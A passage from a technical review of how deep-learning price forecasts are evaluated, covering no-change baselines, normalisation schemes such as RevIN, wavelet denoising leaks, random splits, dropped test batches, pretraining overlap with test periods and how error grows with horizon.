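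ModernTCN's RMSE grows from 731.6 at a four-hour horizon to 1,617.4 at 24 hours, a factor of 2.21. If the RMSE pools all the hours of the horizon, the error of a no-change forecast on a random walk should grow by a factor of 2.24. ModernTCN may therefore be doing little more than repeating the last price, but a model that beat the no-change forecast by the same small percentage at both horizons would show the same growth.

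Saidd finds that 33 of the 36 pairs of networks differ significantly in rank, but those tests compare the networks only with one another, so all nine could still lose to a no-change forecast. His classical baseline, the LSTM, can't replace that forecast, since almost any forecast would beat the LSTM on the assets where it failed. Saidd doesn't include the missing no-change forecast among the eight limitations he lists.

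He also reports directional accuracy, which averages 50.08 percent over 54 combinations of model, asset class and horizon and ranges from 49.58 to 50.92 percent. He suggests that hourly price changes may have no predictable sign, or that training on squared error may pull the forecasts towards a flat line, whose small fluctuations then have random signs. His design can't distinguish between these explanations.

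The simple baseline for directional accuracy is a rule that always predicts a rise. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, fine-tuned the foundation model TimesFM on US stocks and examined an earlier result of about 80 percent accuracy. Under the conditions that had produced that result, prices rose in about 70 percent of cases, and the fine-tuned model scored below 70 percent. On the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500, the model did not beat the always-up rule at any horizon, and at six months it did worse.

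### Why the no-change forecast is hard to beat

Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of σ, that a model's forecasts of them have a standard deviation of s, that both average zero, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The model's mean squared error is then σ² + s² − 2ρσs, while the error from always forecasting zero is σ². Writing k for s/σ, the size of the forecasts relative to the returns, the out-of-sample R² against no change is

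R² = 2ρk − k²

The model beats a forecast of no change only if k is smaller than 2ρ. Its highest possible R² is ρ², which it reaches when k equals ρ.

These limits are tight for financial returns. The small network that Wan and colleagues trained on US stocks produced forecasts whose correlation with hourly returns was 0.046. At that correlation, forecasts can reduce the squared error by at most 0.2 percent, and only if they are about one twentieth as large as the returns. If they were 30 percent as large, R² would be about −6 percent at the same correlation.

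A negative R² can mean that the forecasts contain no information, or that they contain a little information but are too large. Nearly flat forecasts are often the correct result of squared-error training, even though they look like a failure on a chart.

### An early warning from exchange rates

Exchange-Rate, a standard dataset for testing general forecasting models, contains the daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016. Zeng, Chen, Zhang and Xu used it in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), the paper that introduced DLinear. They added a no-change forecast as a baseline, which repeated the last value in the look-back window for the whole horizon.

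On normalised exchange-rate data, repeating the last value gave a mean squared error of 0.081 at a horizon of 96 days. This was about 45 percent lower than the 0.148 of FEDformer, the best Transformer in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues thought the Transformers were predicting false trends because the models had fitted sudden, random changes in the training data. The no-change forecast did poorly on electricity use and road traffic, which have strong daily and weekly cycles. Researchers had been averaging results across these datasets or listing them side by side, so a model could look strong overall while forecasting the only financial dataset less accurately than the no-change baseline.

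DLinear tied with the baseline at 96 days and beat it at 720 days, with an error of 0.643 against 0.823. That is some evidence for a learned model at a long horizon, but the test period of about 1,500 days contains only two separate 720-day stretches. A single long trend in a few currencies could produce the difference.

### The S&P 500 one day ahead

The Transformers in that comparison are now old, but more recent work on prices has reached similar results. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. They trained on the first 80 percent of their data, which run from January 2006 to July 2025, and tested on the last 966 trading days, which include the fall in share prices in 2022 and the rally that followed.

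The models received nine inputs: the latest close, an index of expected volatility, a dollar index, the US policy interest rate, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three indicators calculated from past prices. The neural networks received five days of these inputs at a time. Sitaula and Opitz tried 12 LSTMs and 12 plain recurrent networks (RNNs) of different sizes, with one to three layers. They chose each network's training settings on validation data and trained each one 30 times, for 720 runs. They also fitted five kinds of linear regression.

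| Forecast | Mean RMSE (index points) | Compared with no change | Correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | | 0.9973 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | +0.81 | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | +0.90 | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | +1.25 | 0.9971 |
| Best linear regression (Lasso) | 54.63 | +1.47 | 0.9971 |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | +3.11 | 0.9970 |

No network configuration or linear regression had a lower average error than the no-change forecast. The 24 network configurations had average errors from 53.97 to 58.79. A three-layer RNN beat linear regression by 1.2 percent, and if the table left out the no-change forecast, a reader would probably take that as evidence that the RNN can forecast the index.

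The comparison slightly favours the networks, because Sitaula and Opitz picked the representative of each family by its average error on the test set, which tends to make the chosen configuration look better than it is. For the best configuration, they report 53.97 in the results table and 54.62 in the text, but both are worse than the no-change forecast.

Averaging the forecasts of ten runs to reduce the effect of random training differences gave an RMSE of 53.90 for the LSTM and 53.71 for the RNN. Neither average differed significantly in accuracy from the no-change forecast in a Diebold–Mariano test (p = 0.178 and 0.250).

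Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge that the test set is too small to show a meaningful difference, so their result isn't evidence that the forecasts are equally good. Their published statistics imply that the squared error would have to differ by about 4 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, but a realistic gain on daily returns is below 1 percent. The study is therefore strong evidence against the 30 to 40 percent improvements that some earlier papers appear to show on this task, but it can't rule out a very small improvement.

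Forecasting price levels may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. The S&P 500 was at about 4,500 when the test period began and passed 6,000 before it ended, so the networks had to forecast levels that were not in their training data. They also had to learn to copy the latest close almost exactly before they could beat the no-change forecast, which does this by definition. A network that forecasts returns instead can match the no-change forecast by outputting zero. Sitaula and Opitz suggest that future work forecast returns and try attention-based models, which they did not test.

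### Foundation models on five US stocks

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tests newer models on stock returns, using daily data for Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan Chase and Meta. Six pretrained models, including TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and two generations of Chronos, made forecasts without further training. Five other networks, including PatchTST and iTransformer, were trained from scratch on each stock's history. Every model used 512 days of data to forecast the next 20 trading days, in ten windows between August 2024 and February 2026.

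The pretrained models won eight of the ten tasks on MAE. The ten tasks are really five, because Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin scored each stock once on ordinary returns and once on logarithmic returns, which are nearly identical for daily moves. The winners on ordinary returns were:

| Stock | Model with the lowest MAE | MAE compared with a zero-return forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | TimesFM 2.5 | 3.2% higher |
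| Amazon | Chronos | 8.6% lower |
| Alphabet | Moirai 2.0 | 22.9% lower |
| JPMorgan Chase | TimesFM 2.5 | 4.7% higher |
| Meta | iTransformer | 5.2% higher |

The best model did worse than forecasting zero every day on three of the five stocks, and also on three of the five when the target was logarithmic returns. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin describe the gains as small and sparse. They report significance tests for ten pairs of model and stock and find a significant improvement in two, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Alphabet (p = 0.042 for both). They did not correct for the number of tests. If no model had any skill and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass at the 5 percent level.

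The gain on Alphabet is large, though. If the error distribution kept the same shape, a 22.9 percent reduction in MAE would correspond to an R² of about 41 percent, while Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves put typical figures for stock returns below 1 percent. An effect that large is a reason to check the data before attributing the gain to the model.

Their own tables give reasons for doubt. Chronos is 19 percent better than a zero forecast on Alphabet's ordinary returns and 4 percent worse on its logarithmic returns, although the two targets differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point on a typical day. Each row lists a model's MAE and its improvement over the zero forecast, so a reader can calculate the zero forecast's MAE, which should be the same for every model on a given stock. For Apple's logarithmic returns, it is 0.0101 in the row for TimesFM and 0.0121 in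 the row for Chronos. The most likely explanation is that the two models were scored on different days.

Ranking the models in the published tables by their improvement over the zero forecast, instead of by mean absolute error, changes the winner in six of the ten tasks. On Apple, TimesFM has the lowest error, but it is about 3 percent worse than the zero forecast on what seem to be its own test days. Chronos is about 0.5 percent better than the zero forecast on its days, so it becomes the winner. Chronos also replaces TimesFM on JPMorgan Chase. On Meta, the winner becomes a simple autoregression, which predicts the next return from the last one, and even that is 0.1 percent worse than the zero forecast. These changes don't explain the Alphabet result, but they are a good reason to wait for a replication.

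The study also shows that a model's apparent performance depends heavily on which simple forecast it is compared with. On Apple's logarithmic returns, TimesFM has an MAE 37 percent lower than a forecast that repeats the return from five trading days earlier, but about 3 percent higher than a forecast of zero. Repeating an old return adds that day's noise to the forecast, so a model can beat this baseline without any knowledge of the market.

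Other tests of pretrained models on financial data have had mixed results. Upadhyay, who tested such models on index futures, cites 2025 work by Marconi in which Chronos and TTM, another pretrained model, were competitive on some financial tasks without further training, but specialised models did equally well.

### Returns, spreads and bank data

If deep models struggle because returns have little structure, they should do better on financial series that have more. Jeremiah Bejarano of the US Office of Financial Research and six coauthors tested this in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*. They ran about a dozen methods on 25 datasets, giving each method only the past values of the series it was forecasting. Twelve of the datasets are returns on assets such as shares, bonds and currencies. Five are basis spreads, the gaps between prices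 that should be nearly equal, such as those of a Treasury bond and a futures contract on it. The other eight mostly cover banks and financial intermediaries.

The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) gives the results by family of methods:

| Data | Family | Median MASE | Median R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Historical average | 0.746 | 0.000 |
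| Returns | Classical statistical | 0.832 | −0.038 |
| Returns | Hybrid | 0.812 | −0.025 |
| Returns | Deep learning | 0.726 | −0.029 |
| Basis spreads | Historical average | 1.784 | 0.000 |
| Basis spreads | Classical statistical | 0.691 | 0.569 |
| Basis spreads | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Basis spreads | Deep learning | 0.492 | 0.624 |
| Other series | Historical average | 1.823 | 0.000 |
| Other series | Classical statistical | 0.818 | 0.030 |
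| Other series | Hybrid | 0.786 | 0.097 |
| Other series | Deep learning | 0.805 | 0.044 |

R² compares a model with the historical average rather than with a forecast of no change, though the difference matters little for returns over short steps. No family of models has a positive median R² on returns, so the typical model in each family does no better than the average of past returns.

Yet deep learning has a lower median MASE on returns than the historical average, 0.726 against 0.746, an apparent improvement of 2.7 percent. Both results can be right, partly because MASE uses absolute errors and R² uses squared errors, which give large misses more weight. Suppose the historical average is off by 1 percentage point on nine days out of ten and by 3 points on the tenth, when the price moves sharply, while a network is off by 0.94 points on the nine days and by 3.25 on the tenth. The network's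 mean absolute error is 1.171 against 1.2, which is 2.4 percent lower, but its mean squared error is 1.851 against 1.8, so its R² is −0.029.

Taking medians across datasets can produce the same pattern. Suppose the historical average has MASEs of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 on three datasets and a network has 0.52, 0.73 and 1.04. The network has the lower median but is worse on two of the three datasets, where its R² is likely to be negative. In the actual table, the median for the historical average covers 12 results, while the median for deep learning covers 72, from six models on the same 12 datasets, and the two medians may come from different datasets.

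Deep learning's mean R² on returns is −0.258, far below its median, so some models must have done very badly on some datasets. A MASE of 0.726 is not impressive in itself, because a constant forecast of zero can score about 0.71 when a study computes MASE on returns.

The newer methods do well on basis spreads. The Office of Financial Research describes the gain as a doubling of predictive accuracy and attributes it to recurring patterns, such as funding pressure around the end of each quarter. Much of the gain is available without deep learning, though, since classical methods already reach a median R² of 0.569. Deep learning raises that to 0.624 and lowers the median MASE by 29 percent compared with classical methods.

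The historical average is also a weak baseline for a spread that moves slowly. If a spread's value at the forecast date has a correlation of 0.9 with today's value, the no-change forecast has an R² of about 0.8 against the historical average, which is higher than any median in the table. An R² of 0.624 therefore doesn't show by itself that a model beats no change. The MASE of 0.492 is better evidence. If its denominator is the usual one-step error of the no-change forecast on the training data, the model's error is about half as large. A row in the table for the no-change forecast on the same test data would show whether the models beat it.

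On the remaining series, deep learning and classical methods perform similarly. Deep learning has a slightly higher median R² (0.044 against 0.030) but a lower mean (0.124 against 0.264). *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026), a study of daily futures from 2010 to 2025, recommends that researchers report how noisy, seasonal and unstable their target series are, because these properties largely determine how well a model does.

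### Ranking stocks against one another

All the studies so far measure how far a forecast is from the outcome. Someone choosing among thousands of shares only needs to predict whether one share will do better than another, which is easier. A forecast can help with that even if it has a larger squared error than a forecast of zero.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, provide the strongest evidence of this kind. They used daily returns, minus the risk-free interest rate, from 94 countries and regions between 1990 and 2023. Their main test covers about 18 million daily returns on US shares from 2001 to 2023. They re-estimated the models each year on the data available up to then. They computed R² against a forecast of zero, following Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who found that machine learning could improve stock forecasts when it combined many predictors.

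They also used the forecasts to build a portfolio. At the end of each day, they ranked the shares by forecast return, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with half the money on each side. They then computed the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability and adjusts the result to a yearly scale. The US stock market has had a long-run ratio well below 1.

The strongest conventional method was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. With 512 days of past returns as input, it had an R² of −0.03 percent, marginally worse than forecasting zero. Its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 and an annual return of 47 percent before trading costs.

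Forecasts with a negative R² can still produce a profitable portfolio, because R² penalizes forecasts that are too large, while a portfolio built from rankings depends only on their order. Suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of only 0.02 with the next day's returns across shares, and those returns have a standard deviation of 3 percent. The best possible R² is then 0.04 percent, and it turns negative once the standard deviation of the forecasts exceeds 4 percent of that of the returns. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the top tenth lie on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Those shares should beat the average by 0.02 × 1.75 × 3, or about 0.105 percent, the next day, and the bottom tenth should trail it by as much. A portfolio with half its money in buying the top tenth and half in shorting the bottom tenth therefore gains about 0.1 percent a day, or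 26 percent a year, and much of the noise in single shares averages out.

Foundation models pretrained on general data did badly. With five days of input, the largest Chronos model had an R² of −46.86 percent. If its correlation with returns was near zero, its forecasts must have been about two thirds as large as the returns. With 512 days of input, its R² was −1.37 percent and its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. Fine-tuning it on financial data lowered the R² at that length to −1.89 percent, and the fine-tuned model's best Sharpe ratio at any input length was 0.07.

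Rahimikia and colleagues then trained smaller versions of the same models from scratch on financial data alone. A small Chronos model trained on US returns reached a Sharpe ratio of 5.42 with 512 days of input, though CatBoost had a better R². A 20-million-parameter version of TimesFM, trained on data on company characteristics and returns from all the countries, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. Replacing the company data with artificial series gave similar gains, so the improvement seems to come more from the amount and variety of training data than from information about the companies.

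This is evidence against the claim that deep models learn nothing from past returns. Training from scratch each year also avoids the risk that a public model's training data overlaps with the test period. But the advantage over CatBoost appears only in some set-ups, and Rahimikia and colleagues conclude that foundation models don't consistently beat strong conventional methods.

Trading costs reduce the gains sharply. CatBoost's annual return of 47 percent is about 19 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a day, and the portfolio trades every day. With costs of 20 basis points, some models still had positive Sharpe ratios, but at 40 basis points every model in the cost tables had a negative one.

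## How do normalisation and data preparation change the score?

Researchers adjust, clean and rescale prices before feeding them to a network, and some also smooth them. These steps can change a score as much as a new architecture does.

### What normalisation does to a rising price

Z-score normalisation subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

z = (y − μ) / σ

Min–max normalisation maps the lowest price to 0 and the highest to 1:

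m = (y − min) / (max − min)

Both formulas leak information from the test data if their constants come from the whole series instead of the training data alone. Rolling scaling recomputes μ and σ at each time step from recent observations, such as the past year. Instance normalisation computes them separately for each look-back window. A simpler variant subtracts the window's last price from every price in it.

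Suppose an index ranges from 700 to 4,500 points in the training data, with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 800. It reaches 6,300 in the test period, and the whole series has a mean of 2,600 and a standard deviation of 1,400. When the index stands at 6,000, the past year has a mean of 5,600 and a standard deviation of 250, while the look-back window has a mean of 5,900 and a standard deviation of 60. The index rose at the same percentage rate before it reached 4,500.

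| Scheme | Training high (4,500) | Test price (6,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score, training data | 3.13 | 5.00 |
| Min–max, training data | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Z-score, whole series | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Min–max, whole series | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Rolling, past year | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Instance normalisation | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Last price subtracted | 0 | 0 |

If the scaling constants come from the training data, the network receives a test input of 5.00 after training on values no higher than 3.13. Min–max scaling over the whole series puts every value between 0 and 1, but the test price is still well above the training high. A linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares makes the same forecasts with either set of constants, because its coefficients can undo any shift or change of scale. The leak from whole-series constants matters more for a network whose output can't exceed 1. Such a network can't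 forecast above 4,500 with training constants, but with whole-series constants it can forecast up to 6,300, the index's future high.

The rolling and per-window schemes remove the problem, since both dates give the same input. The most widely used is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which *NoRIN* (2026) describes as a near-universal component of modern forecasting models. For a window with mean μ and variance σ², it computes

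x̃ = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where the network learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After the network has produced a forecast ỹ in these units, RevIN reverses the steps:

ŷ = √(σ² + ε) (ỹ − β) / γ + μ

For prices, it matters which reference value the scheme subtracts. If it subtracts the last price, a network that outputs zero reproduces the no-change forecast. With RevIN (taking γ as 1 and β as 0), an output of zero means the average price of the window. On a random walk whose steps have variance s², the squared gap between the last price and the average of L prices is, on average,

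s² (L − 1)(2L − 1) / (6L)

If hourly price changes are independent with mean zero and variance s², the gap between the last price and the average of a 24-hour window has a variance of about 7.5 s². Forecasting the window average one hour ahead therefore gives an RMSE about 2.9 times that of the no-change forecast. A network can learn to correct for this gap, but subtracting the last price instead of the window average removes it before training.

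Even ε, the small constant RevIN adds to the variance, can matter. A common value is 0.00001, far larger than the price variance of a very low-priced cryptocurrency. If a coin trades at 0.00002 dollars and its window has a standard deviation of 1 percent, RevIN on raw prices scales typical deviations to about 0.00006 instead of 1, so the network receives an almost flat line. *CryptoL* (2026), a forecasting method for cryptocurrencies, adapts ε to each sample for this reason.

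### Scores on normalised data

Saidd normalised the inputs but converted the forecasts back to prices before scoring them. Many general forecasting benchmarks skip this conversion and report the mean squared error (MSE) on z-scored data:

normalised MSE = (RMSE in price units / σ)²

An RMSE of 50 index points gives a normalised MSE of 0.0069 if the standard deviation of the training data is 600, and 0.0017 if it is 1,200. The forecasts are identical, so the fourfold difference comes only from the training window. A growing index has a larger standard deviation over a longer history, so a study can lower its reported error just by starting its training data earlier.

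A reader can undo the scaling by multiplying the MSE by σ², but only if the paper reports σ. Dividing the MSE by that of a no-change forecast on the same normalised data also removes the effect of scaling, because σ cancels. Neither method works for percentage errors, because subtracting the mean turns prices near the training average into values near zero, and a small miss on such a value becomes a huge percentage. If a researcher scores forecasts in instance-normalised units, each window has its own σ, so a one-point miss in a calm week counts for more than the same miss in a volatile one.

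### Experiments that change only the normalisation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test on market data, reported in *Centering Drives Normalization Gains*. They trained eight networks of about 234,000 parameters each to rank the shares in China's CSI 300 index by their next-day return. Each network received five days of five-minute prices and trading volumes, with or without the input half of RevIN. The score is the daily rank correlation between forecasts and actual returns, averaged over 2025 and three seeds.

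| Network | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.037 | 0.094 |
| State-space model with built-in filters | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| Mamba (state-space) | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| GRU (a simplified LSTM) | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Transformer | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| PatchTST | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Fully connected network | 0.021 | 0.035 |

Normalisation improved all eight networks. It raised the scores of the top six by 0.038 to 0.057, while those six differ by at most 0.011 once they are all normalised. None of the differences among the six is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If a researcher proposed the Transformer as a new model and normalised the inputs for that model alone, it would score 0.083 and beat every unnormalised rival by a wide margin, although it is the weakest of the six when all are normalised.

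Chen and colleagues then tested the two steps of standardisation separately. Subtracting the window mean raised the GRU's score from 0.036 to 0.088, as much as full standardisation did, while dividing by the standard deviation alone gave 0.033. They explain that a share at 10 yuan and a share at 100 yuan can have the same return tomorrow. In logarithms, the difference in price is roughly a constant offset, which subtracting the mean removes. On a simple linear network, subtracting the mean gave only 56 percent of the gain from full standardisation. Architecture still made some difference, since PatchTST and the fully connected network lagged behind even with normalised inputs. The study covers one market and one test year.

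In that experiment, normalisation barely changed the order of the networks when all of them received it. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, found much larger changes in a broader test of 11 models with 16 combinations of preparation steps. They used about 29,000 series from the M4 competition, which cover finance, industry, demography and other fields. With z-scores alone, PatchTST had a MASE of 2.66 and Informer, an older Transformer without built-in normalisation, had 5.51. Taking differences between consecutive values before the z-score raised PatchTST's MASE to 3.04 and lowered Informer's to 2.25. It also lowered the MASE of a plain fully connected network from 4.86 to 2.21, so both models overtook PatchTST.

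Most M4 series are not prices, but the result is relevant here because differencing a price series means training on price changes instead of levels. Padilha and colleagues also picked the best of the 16 combinations for each series, which moved Informer from last to second by average rank. That comparison is less convincing because it chooses the combination after seeing the errors, which no forecaster could do. It also favours models with erratic results, which gain the most from 16 attempts.

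No normalisation scheme is best everywhere. Experiments in *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (2026) suggest that Transformers forecasting general benchmark data may do better when normalisation preserves the overall scale. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) removed RevIN's components one at a time and found several redundant or harmful.

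The models in Saidd's ranking differ in normalisation as well as architecture. Second-placed PatchTST has RevIN built in and first-placed ModernTCN offers it as an option, but a standard LSTM does not include it. The LSTM failed badly on Bitcoin and the Dow Jones index but came fairly close to the best model on the euro. Saidd attributes the errors to failed convergence. The LSTM may have struggled with price levels that were rare or absent in its training data, since Bitcoin and the Dow rose a lot over the sample while the euro stayed in a narrower range. Training the same LSTM with RevIN would show how much of the gap comes from normalisation.

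### Smoothed prices and denoised targets

Many stock-forecasting papers smooth prices before training. *Analyzing the critical steps in deep learning-based stock forecasting* (Akşehir and Kılıç, 2024) reviews 49 studies and treats noise removal as one of the steps towards a successful model. A common method is wavelet denoising, which splits a series into a smooth part and finer detail, shrinks or removes the detail, and rebuilds the series.

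Removing the finest detail with the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of neighbouring prices with their average. If an index closes at 5,000 today and 5,100 tomorrow, both values become 5,050, so today's smoothed price contains half of tomorrow's move. A model that receives both the raw and the smoothed price could calculate tomorrow's close exactly, as 2 × 5,050 − 5,000.

Smoothing the test target as well lowers the error without improving the forecasts, because the model no longer has to match real prices. On a random walk, replacing each block of four prices with its average lowers the RMSE of the no-change forecast by 17 percent, since the smoothed price doesn't move within a block. In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 test, the same reduction would lower the no-change forecast's RMSE from 53.16 points to about 44.

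Sitaula and Opitz name denoised targets as one of three practices that make published results look too good, along with leaving out the no-change forecast and reporting only the best of many training runs. They say that denoised targets can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points and best-run reporting by 1 to 3, and that the three practices together can lower it from about 55 to about 34. The 34 is an estimate, not an experimental result, since every results table in the study uses prices without denoising. Leaving out a baseline doesn't change a model's RMSE, so the other two practices would have to account for the whole 21-point drop, which is possible but near the top of their combined range of 11 to 23.

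Sitaula and Opitz cite Bao, Yue and Rao (2017), *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders*, for denoising both training and test targets. But in the method section of that paper, Bao and colleagues describe using the Haar wavelet to denoise the input of a network that forecast the next day's close of six stock indices, and they define the error against the "actual value". They don't say there that they smoothed the test target, or whether they ran the wavelet separately on the training and test data.

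Their accuracy also gives little sign of a leak. The best network's MAPE on the S&P 500 averaged 1.1 percent from October 2010 to September 2016. The index's annual volatility was roughly 15 percent in those years, which implies a MAPE of about 0.7 percent for a no-change forecast. So the best network probably did worse than that forecast, which Bao and colleagues left out of their comparison. The network's Theil's U of 0.007 isn't evidence of skill either, because it is the older U1 coefficient.

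Wavelet denoising remains common. The 2025 study *Enhancing stock index prediction* applied a three-level decomposition to S&P 500 closing prices from 2008 to 2016. The 2026 study *Enhancing Deep Learning Forecasts with Wavelet Decomposition*, on Ghana's stock index, lists min–max scaling and the wavelet step before building the training sequences. Test data could therefore have leaked into training, though the order of the steps doesn't prove that it did.

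*WaVeFuse* (2026) uses a more careful design, estimating the denoising thresholds from the training data and applying them unchanged to later data. This stops leakage through the thresholds. The wavelet must also use only past prices during the test period, or each smoothed input will still depend on prices from the following days.

### Adjusted prices and cleaning rules

When a company splits each share into ten, the quoted price falls by about 90 percent, although shareholders lose nothing. Data providers usually rescale all earlier prices, which is called back-adjusting, so that a model doesn't train on a false return of −90 percent. But back-adjusted price levels contain information about the future. A share with an adjusted price of 0.10 dollars in 1995 that actually traded at 50 dollars must have split many times since, and companies mostly split shares that have risen. Adjusting for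 dividends also changes all earlier prices whenever a company pays a new one, so researchers who download the same share's history a year apart get different numbers.

In its CSI 300 experiment, *Centering Drives Normalization Gains* avoided these problems by using unadjusted prices as inputs and back-adjusted prices only to calculate the returns it forecast. It also corrected a rescaling of prices on 28 September 2020 in Qlib, a public archive of market data. Without that correction, returns calculated across that date would be false.

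Rules for missing data affect the score too. Nuñez Perez, Aguilar Mosqueda and colleagues (2026) document theirs in unusual detail in *Leakage-Controlled Horizon-Specific Model Selection for Daily Equity Forecasting*. They remove duplicate dates, drop rows without a closing price and fill other gaps with the last known value. Filling in missing closing prices instead would make forecasting look easier. If a researcher fills every Saturday and Sunday in a daily currency series with Friday's close, two of every seven price changes become zero, and the RMSE of the no-change forecast falls by about 15 percent.

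Nuñez Perez and colleagues also cap extreme returns in the training data, which makes training more stable. Capping returns in the test data would remove the largest misses from the score.

### Random splits and overlapping targets

A random split assigns individual days to training or testing by chance, so most test days have training days on both sides. A model can then interpolate between known prices instead of forecasting. On a random walk, the average of the previous and next day's prices has an RMSE 29 percent below that of the no-change forecast, but a real forecast can't use the next day's price.

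The size of this effect depends on how well a model can memorise neighbouring observations. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) gives an example using a ship's operating data. With a random split, two models that combine many decision trees had R² values of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for four linear models. With a chronological split, the tree models' training and test scores diverged sharply.

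Leakage also occurs when researchers cut a series into overlapping input sequences before they split it. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), this mistake lowered an LSTM's RMSE by 19 percent, from 2.087 to 1.684, in the worst case, with ten-fold cross-validation. The effect was smaller in other set-ups.

A chronological split can also leak test data into training when the target covers several days. If the test period starts on Monday and the target is a five-day return, the target of a training example from the previous Friday covers the first five days of the test period. Nuñez Perez and colleagues therefore remove the examples whose targets overlap the boundary. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a less obvious leak, in which a one-day-ahead model uses summary statistics covering the whole day it is forecasting.

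### Dropped test batches

Networks process test data in batches of, say, 32 windows, and the last batch is usually incomplete. Code that many forecasting papers inherited from the Informer project discards this batch, so the score depends on the batch size. Qiu and colleagues documented the problem in their 2024 benchmark, TFB.

Discarding the last incomplete batch has little effect on a large test set, but test sets in finance are often short. A test year of 242 trading days gives 242 one-day forecasts. With a batch size of 32, the code discards the last 18, and with a batch size of 128 it discards 114, or 47 percent. If the windows are in date order, the discarded ones are the most recent. Two researchers could get different errors from the same trained model and data because one had a graphics card with more memory and chose a larger batch.

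The 2026 audit *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* found that several official code repositories, including those of FreTS, PITS and TimeKAN, still had the fault in their default settings in September 2026. The code for xPatch, another forecasting model, deliberately discards the last batch to match published baselines, and its documentation points to separate results without the fault. Some papers print tables from both before and after the correction, and only the corrected tables are suitable for comparison.

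### Pretrained models that may have seen the test period

A foundation model's pretraining data may include the test period, so future prices can influence its forecasts even when the input history contains none. The test by Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin begins in August 2024, and several of its pretrained models came out in 2025, so some overlap is possible. Meyer and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) that leaving the forecast series out of pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem, since related series from the same period can also carry the information. For example, pretraining on Nasdaq futures up to 2025 gives a model some information about the S&P 500 in 2025.

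Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, tested whether training on data from after the forecast date makes a model look better. They used the finance-specific models of Rahimikia and colleagues, who trained a separate version on data up to the end of each year. For every monthly forecast of the US stock market's return above the risk-free rate, Chen and colleagues compared the version trained on data up to the end of the previous year with three versions whose training data ran past the forecast date. All versions received the same return history as input.

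Among models trained on US shares, the versions whose training data extended past the forecast date had a higher squared error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median gap was about 6 percent of the error of a historical-average forecast. On the same scale, adding one more year of data from before the forecast date reduced the error by 0.7 points, while adding the first year that extended past it increased the error by 5.7 points.

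The arithmetic of squared error helps to explain this result. If the original forecast has an error e and the later version changes the forecast by d, the new squared error is

(e − d)² = e² − 2ed + d²

Changing a forecast by d lowers the mean squared error only if twice the mean of ed exceeds the mean of d², where e is the actual return minus the original forecast. The later versions changed their forecasts a lot, but the changes weren't towards the actual returns often enough to lower the error. For one model, moving to the first exposed version reversed the predicted sign in 28 percent of months.

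The result depends on the training data. When the models were trained on shares from many countries, the median effect on US forecasts changed sign, and the exposed versions were 1.4 points better. Chen and colleagues stress that testing an exposed model is unfair even when its forecasts score worse. Their models are fairly small and trained on returns. A much larger model trained on price levels could memorise the path of a famous series such as Bitcoin, but their experiment doesn't test this.

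Researchers can avoid the problem by retraining every year, as Rahimikia and colleagues did, or by using a model that has never seen real data. Padilha and colleagues used a version of Chronos-2 pretrained only on artificial series. With z-scores alone, it had a MASE of 2.29 on the M4 data, better than PatchTST and close to the best classical methods.

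## What changes when studies forecast different horizons?

Two studies' errors aren't comparable if one forecasts an hour ahead and the other a day ahead, even when both prepare the same data in the same way. Forecast error grows with the horizon, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How fast error grows

On a random walk, the price h steps ahead is today's price plus h independent shocks, each with variance s²:

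y(t+h) − y(t) = e(t+1) + … + e(t+h)

The left-hand side is the error of the no-change forecast. The variances of the shocks add up to hs², so

RMSE at step h = s√h

Many studies forecast every step up to the horizon and pool the squared errors before taking the root. The variances s², 2s², …, hs² have an average of s²(h+1)/2, so

pooled RMSE over steps 1 to h = s√((h+1)/2)

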